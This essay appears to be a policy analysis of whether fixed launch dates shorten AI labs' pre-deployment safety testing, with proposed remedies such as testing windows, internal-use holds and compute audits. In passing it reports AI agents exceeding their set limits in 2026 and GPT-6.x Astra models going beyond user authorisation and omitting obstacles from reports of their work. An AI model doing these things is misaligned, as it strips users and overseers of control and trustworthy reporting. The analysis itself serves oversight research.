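OpenAI says that only its safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. That is hard to reconcile with its team member's account of testing squeezed into a week and a fallback plan agreed in advance. The company also promised to allow more time for the process in future, which it would have had less reason to do if the schedule had depended only on the tests.

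Showing that the short test missed anything is harder. After the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and promised not to release models rated "high". The company says the later tests were flawed and the original rating was right. A longer test might have stopped the release if the researcher was right, or at least settled the disagreement before the public had the model if OpenAI was.

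There is therefore strong evidence that a fixed date shortened GPT-4o's final tests, though the evidence that those tests missed a serious risk is disputed. Neither article describes the May date as a public promise, so the case is evidence about the effect of a private launch date. A public date would probably have been at least as hard to move.

### GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Ten days earlier, after Google's Gemini 3 had done well on public leaderboards, Altman had declared a "code red", an instruction to prioritise ChatGPT over other projects. He told teams to pause work on the video app Sora 2, for example, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*.

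According to TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*, *The Verge* reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2's planned release from later in December to the 9th. If so, the change brought the planned release forward by about three weeks at most, and OpenAI released the model two days after the new date.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, disagreed with this account. She said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for its timing (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). She also said OpenAI had been building the model for many months and customers had been trying it for several weeks. Kahn points out that the model must then have existed before the code red.

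This is good evidence against the idea that OpenAI built GPT-5.2 in a panic, but it is weak evidence about the safety tests. The customers, who included the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, helped test how well the model performed. They could have done this for a month without anyone checking whether the model would help to make a weapon. OpenAI may also have changed the model after the customers got it. Even if the model was months old, the company could still have moved the launch forward and shortened the final safety checks.

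Garner writes in *When Speed Beats Perfection*, a commentary on the release, that some OpenAI employees wanted to give GPT-5.2 "more time in the oven" but managers overruled them. The phrase sounds like a complaint about an unfinished product, and probably isn't how a tester would ask for time to repeat a failed biology test.

The *Journal*'s coverage of the code red includes safety warnings from staff, but these were about how OpenAI trained GPT-4o and its updates, not how long anyone tested GPT-5.2. According to notes on its article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, some employees had warned that OpenAI could make a model unsafe by training it too heavily on the answers users preferred.

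The staff who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 were probably worried about quality rather than safety, although the two concerns can overlap. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, some staff thought it was too inconsistent and not safe enough, according to Kahn and colleagues. The team that makes models more helpful and safer was still refining o1 after the launch. A source blamed the timing of the release on Altman's wish to impress investors during a funding round, not on a promised date.

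On the four checks, the evidence that a deadline shortened testing is much weaker for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-4o. OpenAI reportedly moved the launch date forward, but no account describes a change to the test plan as a result. GPT-5.1 would be the natural comparison, but OpenAI was under pressure from competitors then too. Managers refused a request for a delay, but the request probably didn't come from safety testers.

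Competition is the better-supported explanation for the timing. GPT-5.2 seems to have been more than the small step implied by its version number. On OpenAI's test of professional work, it matched or beat human experts 70.9% of the time, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5 four months earlier. That test covers office tasks and doesn't measure dangerous abilities, but a gain that large is a reason to test for those again.

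### OpenAI's delays

Companies have also moved their dates for safety reasons. The clearest early example is OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, so the developer can't withdraw it if a problem appears later. Altman had promised the model for June, then moved it to later in the summer because of an unexpected research result. On 11 July, he postponed the launch planned for the following week without setting a new date, saying that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on 5 August.

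The second delay is good evidence that a company can postpone a publicly stated release date to do more testing, especially because Altman said more tests were needed without saying that the model had already failed one. But OpenAI lost little by waiting, since a delay of a few weeks still allowed a summer release and the company wasn't relying on a free model for revenue. It also had more to lose from launching too soon than it had with GPT-4o, because this release was irreversible.

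In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after AI agents went beyond the limits set for them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Neither pause shows how a company treats a promised launch date, and stopping a training run doesn't guarantee testers more time with the finished model.

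OpenAI's pause is more relevant to deadlines because it came in August, just before the month set for its research intern. The GPT-6 Astra rollout followed within weeks, and Astra was the first model the company had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, according to Kahn.

Meeting the research goal did not require a public release, and OpenAI is not known to have refused a request for more testing time, though the timing may look suspicious. The rating makes thorough testing more important, but it isn't evidence that testing was short. To establish that the deadline affected testing, a reader would need to know when OpenAI chose the release date and what the test plan was before the August pause.

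OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. The reported faults concerned whether the model stayed within what users had authorised and accurately told them what it had done. Experts were already responding in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* on 29 September, the day of OpenAI's developer conference. A conference is an obvious occasion for a launch, so stopping one that week was probably expensive. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had kept to a date chosen because of a conference, even though its testers wanted more time.

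The difference may be that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests, whereas the GPT-4o team was asking for time to look for problems. Managers have a specific reason to stop after a failed test, but only the possibility of finding one when a team asks for more time. If companies respond mainly to failures, a short test can protect a launch date because testers don't have time to find anything alarming. GPT-4o's fallback plan had the same weakness, since it depended on finding something alarming within the week. The open-weight model is a counterexample, and three cases can't establish a general rule.

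Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the halt but said such decisions shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. His warning is relevant to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks later although it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles when reporting on its work. This fault resembles one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged it less serious, and nothing suggests that a deadline was responsible.

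### Anthropic's delays

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays, and news reports differ on which lasted six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six-week delay as a delay to a model's public release, while *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) describe it as a delay to training.

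In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic put off "the pretraining of our next model" "from November to January". Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. A model that hasn't started pretraining is months away from launch.

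Johnson's article also quotes the passages that probably caused the confusion. Amodei described two other delays, without saying how long either lasted:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, pushing back some launches, because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough. These are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring.

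These two cases are more relevant to pre-deployment testing than the six weeks. In the first, Anthropic put off a launch to work on safeguards. In the second, staff got more time to test a model before their colleagues could use it freely. But Amodei didn't name the models in these passages or give their original dates, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic gave up a date it had promised to anyone or changed a plan that was still flexible.

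The six-week delay was meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January wasn't good enough. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on AI progress may be much smaller than that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. An outsider would need the original training schedule to rule this out.

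Starting training later doesn't necessarily allow more time for testing, either. Suppose Anthropic had planned to pretrain a model from November to March, finish the rest of its training in April and test it in May for a June launch. If pretraining starts six weeks late and the launch date stays the same, no time is left for testing. Testers benefit only if the launch is delayed at least as long as the training, or if the extra work at the start leaves fewer problems to fix later.

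Amodei also announced a trial of a 14-day hold on using new frontier models for some research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he presents such steps as voluntary examples that could encourage other companies to act responsibly. That gives Anthropic a reason to publicise its delays, though this motive doesn't make the delays less real.

Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic for the delay. The company had joined the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, ABC News reported. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might have reacted worse to a delay to a promised product. Still, the rise is weak evidence against the assumption that a listed company can't afford to announce a safety delay.

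### Rating the cases

Companies announce the delays that make them look careful, but their refusals to delay usually become public only when staff talk to reporters. Counting the known cases would therefore make deadlines look more flexible than they are, so it is better to rate each case separately.

In the table, "strong" means people involved linked a fixed date to shorter testing and described a refusal to move the date. "Weak" means the timing fits, but nobody has shown that safety testing was shortened. "None" means the known facts don't suggest a deadline effect, though testing may still have been too short.

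| Case | What happened to the date | Other explanations | Evidence for a deadline effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | It stayed fixed when safety teams asked for more time | Google's conference influenced the choice of date; little change in text ability | Strong, for a private launch date |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | It reportedly moved forward after the code red | Competition with Google; staff objections probably concerned quality | Weak |
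| OpenAI's open-weight model, summer 2025 | It moved back for more safety tests | An irreversible release made caution more valuable | None |
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | A training run stopped; no promised launch is known to have moved | A response to incidents and to Astra's hacking ability | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The release began around the month of the research goal | The goal did not require a release | None |
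| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI halted the release | The model failed safety tests | None |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Training stopped for several weeks; no promised launch is known to have moved | A response to incidents | None |
| Anthropic's delayed launches and internal deployment, announced November 2026 | Dates moved back by an unstated amount | Classifiers, testing and monitoring needed more work | None |
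| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of training moved; the effect on the launch is unknown | Security and alignment work; possibly a natural gap between runs | None |

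## Protecting testing time from a fixed date

When GPT-4o's testers asked for more time, OpenAI had already fixed the launch date, and no rule entitled them to more. Their position could have been strengthened by rules that give testers a minimum number of days, or that let someone outside the company delay a release or keep a new model out of use until testers have examined it. Most such rules in place today are voluntary, and all of them leave a company some way to keep its launch date.

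### Minimum testing windows

A minimum testing window is a rule that requires developers to give testers at least a fixed number of days before using or releasing a model. The best-known figure comes from the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which is meant to help developers comply with the AI Act. In Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, developers promise to give their evaluation teams enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the tests. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and testing methods. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks.

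The 20 days aren't binding. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it promise only to allow enough time, with 20 days as an example, so they can still argue that a familiar test needs less. The AI Act is binding, but following the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act. Companies that have signed the Code include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed the safety chapter. The figure of 20 business days also appears in AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the EU's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape what people expect of AI developers worldwide.

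Charnock and colleagues reported that outside evaluators with one to three weeks usually find only the obvious problems, which is the main argument for a window of this length. Under the Code, developers also promise enough computing power for long, parallel and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers to fix bugs that could make a model look weaker than it is. Without these, a team could spend much of its 20 days waiting.

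The Code has exemptions that a company in a hurry could use. A developer doesn't need independent outside testers if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For the second exemption, the new model must not score higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. That exemption is sensible for a minor update, but the developer makes the first judgement, and a launch date gives it a reason to see the update as minor.

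Companies don't seem to treat 20 business days as the minimum for outside tests. The final version of the Code came out in July 2025, and since GPT-5's release that August, every outside testing window of known length has been ten days or shorter. This doesn't prove that anyone broke a promise, because some of those models may have qualified for an exemption, and the developers' own teams may have had longer.

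### Government review before release

Government testers earn nothing from a launch, so their reviews should be less vulnerable to commercial pressure. The US government signed testing agreements with AI developers in May 2026, and an executive order of 2 June set out a voluntary review window of up to 30 days. A full 30 days would be slightly longer than the EU's 20 business days (four weeks). But 30 days is the maximum, so a five-day review would also comply.

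The order also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a clearinghouse with volunteers from industry to find and fix software vulnerabilities, according to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. CGTN adds that President Trump, on his first day back in office, scrapped a 2023 order by President Biden that had required AI companies to share safety test results with the government. A later president could cancel the 2026 review window just as easily.

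The administration drew up a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of policy advocates urged Trump to release it. Without seeing its terms, outsiders can't tell how long government testers are supposed to have, whether they should get the final version of a model, or what happens if they ask for another week.

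Later that month, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. It encourages companies to give outside evaluators close access, much as Anthropic had already promised to do, according to Amodei. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could help protect testing time, but neither deadline guarantees testers any time with a model. The companies also have only four weeks to find an auditor.

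Voluntary access can end at any time. UK AISI, for example, would reportedly not get to test two new models. Amodei therefore wants a law that makes testing mandatory, by government agencies or outside organisations they license. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's release or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports this but expects disputes over individual decisions because the science of assessing these risks is still so weak. A regulator with the power to block a release could wait for evidence, as the FDA did with its follow-up rule for Covid-19 vaccines. No US agency has such power over AI models under the voluntary arrangements.

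### Holds on internal use

A model can cause harm before its release if the developer's own staff use it widely. A hold on internal use keeps a new model out of some or all of the company's work for a fixed period after training.

Anthropic has adopted a narrow waiting period as an experiment. The company promises not to use a model that advances the frontier for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Staff can still use the model for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

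Both holds are mainly meant to slow the process by which AI models help build better ones. They could give testers time as a side effect, but the quoted promise doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular tests during the 14 days. It also doesn't restrict other uses, so Anthropic could release a model to the public on the tenth day and still keep the promise, as long as its own researchers didn't use the model to improve the next one. Anthropic also seems to decide for itself which models advance the frontier.

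Even so, 14 days is much longer than the 24 hours that Anthropic set aside for Claude Mythos Preview. If Anthropic extended the hold to all internal work except testing, those 14 days would protect ten business days of tests.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (annawang, 2026) suggests requiring a developer to send an auditor a checkpoint's hash and then wait a minimum number of days, X, before staff can use that checkpoint for anything except safety tests. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one number in the model would almost certainly produce a different hash, so a developer can't file an unfinished model and later pretend that the finished one has completed the wait.

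The scheme would work like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout training and sends the auditor a hash of each one it wants to use.
2. Safety teams test the checkpoint for X days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime.
3. When the wait is over, the developer may use that checkpoint more widely.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can allow early use of one named checkpoint to deal with a specific incident, and a public body then confirms or cancels the permission.

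The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a waiting period. A minimum capability threshold would exempt harmless models. A developer that wrongly claimed a family was exempt would face a penalty, which Wang does not specify.

She also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint, but rejected the idea because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. She expects the wait will need to get longer over time, because problems with long tasks, memory and groups of agents take longer to appear.

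However, requiring an exact hash match might discourage a company with a launch date from fixing small faults. If testers find one on the ninth day of a ten-day wait, retraining the model to fix it produces a new checkpoint with a new hash, and the ten days start again. One variation Wang mentions would allow a shorter wait for a checkpoint that closely resembles the one already tested, but the developer and the auditor would then have to agree on what counts as close.

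### Checking that a company keeps to a hold

Filing a hash shows which model existed on a certain day, but not which model staff are using. Similarly, *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (Tang, 2026) explains that no outsider can confirm that the public gets the same system an inspector examined. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where each component now normally has a hash that others can check.

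Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one possible solution, in which a developer commits to a particular model and then produces a cryptographic proof that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. They could show that a coding assistant used by staff was an approved model. But a proof about one assistant can't show whether the company also uses a second system that it doesn't mention.

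To find that second system, an auditor would need a record of everything the company's computers were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log each job's computing time, type of work and model. They think auditors could also use these logs to verify waiting periods. For example, an auditor could look for research jobs that ran on a model still in its 14-day hold.

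Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but they think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to measure how a company divides its computers between research and customers. It is less reassuring for a hold, because 6% of a large company's computing power could be plenty for a few researchers to use a forbidden model every day.

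### What a hold would cost

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled how much a hold on using new models for AI research would slow AI progress. Using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress, they estimate that a 60-day hold would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days and a 14-day hold by 37 days. ASI is AI far beyond human ability. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

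Lifland similarly estimates that a hold of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, and a 14-day hold by about four weeks. He calls his assumptions generous, since the longer hold starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same organisation's forecasting model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

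The results could change a lot under other assumptions. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) includes a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a promising result will be useful in the real world. This delayed the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The variant doesn't test a 14-day or 60-day hold, but it shows that one uncertain assumption can matter far more than the hold.

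These estimates are disappointing for people who mainly want to slow AI down. Häggström thinks a 14-day hold is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that dangerous superintelligence is six model generations away and that no progress happens during each hold, which adds up to 84 days of delay. Gould and Bostock's figure for the same hold is less than half that, because in their model research continues during the hold.

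If every company held each new model for 60 days, testers would have about twice as long as the EU's 20 business days, and on these estimates the industry would reach its goals only about four months later. But a company that waited alone could lose much of its lead.

### Testing between launches

In a periodic assessment, evaluators examine a company's models and safety practices at regular intervals, whether or not a release is coming. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is an example. Evaluators don't have to finish such an assessment before a particular launch, and they can look at models already in use inside the company. However, a model that appears the week after an assessment may go months without an outside test. A periodic report also has a due date, which can slip or cause evaluators to rush.

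Embedded evaluators work inside the company all the time, with roughly the same access as employees, so they avoid the gap between assessments. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some, and OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. Parekh compares them to supervisors who work inside banks. Embedded evaluators can prepare tests while a model is still training, and they don't need to spend the first days of a short testing window asking for passwords and debugging an unfamiliar system.

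They may also be the only outsiders who can find out why a test was short. With an employee's access, they could see the original test plan, the date training finished and whether the company refused another week of testing. But they may not be allowed to publish this, and years of working alongside a company's staff could make them reluctant to try. They can only advise unless their contract or a regulator gives them the power to stop a release.

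Amodei also wants companies to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they begin training it or start using it internally. Because these assessments are tied to events in the model's development, the one before internal use moves back if training finishes late, whereas a review planned for a fixed day may come before the model is finished.

### Publishing the working time

The easiest reform is for evaluators to report how long they spent on an evaluation. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* argues that they should disclose enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where possible, for others to repeat it. According to UK AISI, the institute would still let evaluators withhold some details, such as hazardous biological data or methods for getting round safeguards.

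Working time carries no such danger. A useful disclosure would fit in a few lines. It would give the dates of first and final access, the hours staff worked, any days lost to broken access or usage caps, and the tests the evaluators planned but didn't run. METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is already close to this, and OpenAI gave hours for some of GPT-5's red teamers.

Disclosing testing time lets customers, journalists and regulators ask about a short test, but it doesn't give testers more days. The figures may also mislead, because 400 hours of repeating easy tests would look better than 100 hours on a hard one. As with system cards, companies that publish their figures could look worse than those that don't. Requiring every evaluator to use a common format would largely solve this, though confidentiality agreements would have to allow it.

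### Promising evidence instead of a date

A company could also announce conditions for release instead of a fixed date. For example, it could say that it will release the model once testers have finished two full-length runs on the final version, repeated every test the model failed and given the results to an outside evaluator. It could add that it expects this to happen in June. Customers could still plan around that estimate, but a delay in finishing the model would no longer shorten testing.

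Amodei suggests stricter legislation. As Parekh summarises it, once a model passed a certain level of capability, its developer could not train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland objects that this isn't the right way to set the pace for now, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. One difficulty is that there is no agreed way to show that a very capable model is safe enough.

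A condition about completed work avoids some of this difficulty. An auditor can check whether testers repeated a failed test much more easily than whether a model is safe. Completing the required work doesn't mean the model is safe, and a company could require very little. It could also train the model to pass the required tests without fixing the underlying faults, which was Fazl Barez's worry about GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's promise to slow or stop development of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard is a step towards this kind of condition, but it doesn't specify what evidence the company would need.

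### How companies could get round a minimum

A minimum testing period can come to be treated as a maximum. If every launch plan sets aside 20 days for testing, an evaluator who needs 30 has to explain why 20 aren't enough. The Code guards against this to some extent, because developers promise time suited to the risk and to how new the test is, but a manager may remember only the number. Wang's scheme at least starts from the assumption that the number will rise.

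**A reported testing period may include time spent on an unfinished model.** A company might give testers an early version on day one and the final version on day 18, then report a 20-day window. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 20 business days before the release, but the date it received the final one is unknown. A rule could set two minimums, such as 20 business days from first access and ten from final access. This would be better than counting only from final access, which would discourage companies from sharing early versions that help testers prepare.

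**Risk can move to internal use.** If a rule delays only the public release, a company can give the model to its own staff while it waits. In *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI*, Brinton uses METR's data to estimate that between late February and late September 2026, the models available inside Anthropic were consistently more capable than the public ones. He proposes limiting companies to publicly released models for their own research. That would close the gap, but it might shorten testing, because each week of tests before a release would also keep the new model from the company's researchers and give the company another reason to release it quickly.

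**A minimum testing period can affect rivals unevenly.** A voluntary minimum most disadvantages the companies that follow it, since a rival that ignores it can launch first. Even a law would affect some companies more than others. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within eleven weeks, while three consecutive testing windows of 20 business days would take twelve weeks. The company could overlap the windows or claim that a minor update needed less testing. The rule would hardly affect a company with one large release a year. Slowing frequent releases is partly the intention, because they leave less time to learn from each one. But the uneven effect also means that companies will lobby for the version that hurts their competitors more. An American law would not slow Chinese companies, and Amodei puts the US lead over China at six to twelve months at most, according to Parekh.

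### A 20-day window and a launch in three weeks

Suppose a lab finishes training a model on Friday 2 April 2027 and has announced that it will launch the model on Monday 26 April. Testers get the final version on Monday 5 April and want 20 business days to test it. The lab needs another five to repair faults, retest and decide whether to launch. That makes 25 business days, but only 15 are available before the launch. If the lab keeps those five days, testing has to fit into ten.

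The discovery formula from software testing gives a rough estimate of how many more problems a shorter test would miss. With the same invented values as before, cutting the test from 20 days to ten raises the share missed from 8% to 35%.

The lab has four main choices.

| Choice | First customers | General release | Tests of the final version before general release | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
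| Cut the tests | 26 April | 26 April | 10 business days | More faults reach users |
| Start on an earlier checkpoint on 22 March | 26 April | 26 April | 10 business days, after 10 on the earlier version | Later training may have changed the model |
| Release to a small group first | 26 April | 10 May | 20 business days | The first users get the model before testing is finished |
| Postpone the launch | 10 May | 10 May | 20 business days | The lab misses its public date |

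UK AISI cites advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation, that evaluators with limited time should first work out which results matter to the decision. If the lab cuts tests, a good one to drop is a test on which the previous model already scored close to 100%, because the result won't change what the lab does. The lab should keep a test of whether the model helps to make a biological weapon, even if it takes half the available time.

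Hiring more testers or buying more computing power would help with automated tests, so the lab might get more findings from the same ten days. It could then argue that the Code requires only enough time for the tests in question and gives 20 days as an example. Outsiders could judge that argument only if the lab published what it had dropped from its testing.

Starting tests on an earlier checkpoint is the best way to keep the date, but the lab had to decide to do so two weeks before training ended. It works well if the last weeks of training changed the model little. If the final version behaves very differently, much of the early work is useless and the testers have only ten days again.

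A small first release is suited to managing misuse risks, because the lab can choose the users, watch what they do and withdraw the model. It does not work for an open-weight model, for which postponement is by far the safest choice. None of the four choices addresses risks inside the company if staff began using the model on 5 April, so the lab would also need to pause internal use during the tests.

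The lab could have avoided the problem by promising to launch the model 25 business days after training ended and giving late April or May only as an estimate. The launch would then have moved to 10 May without anyone having to ask for a delay.
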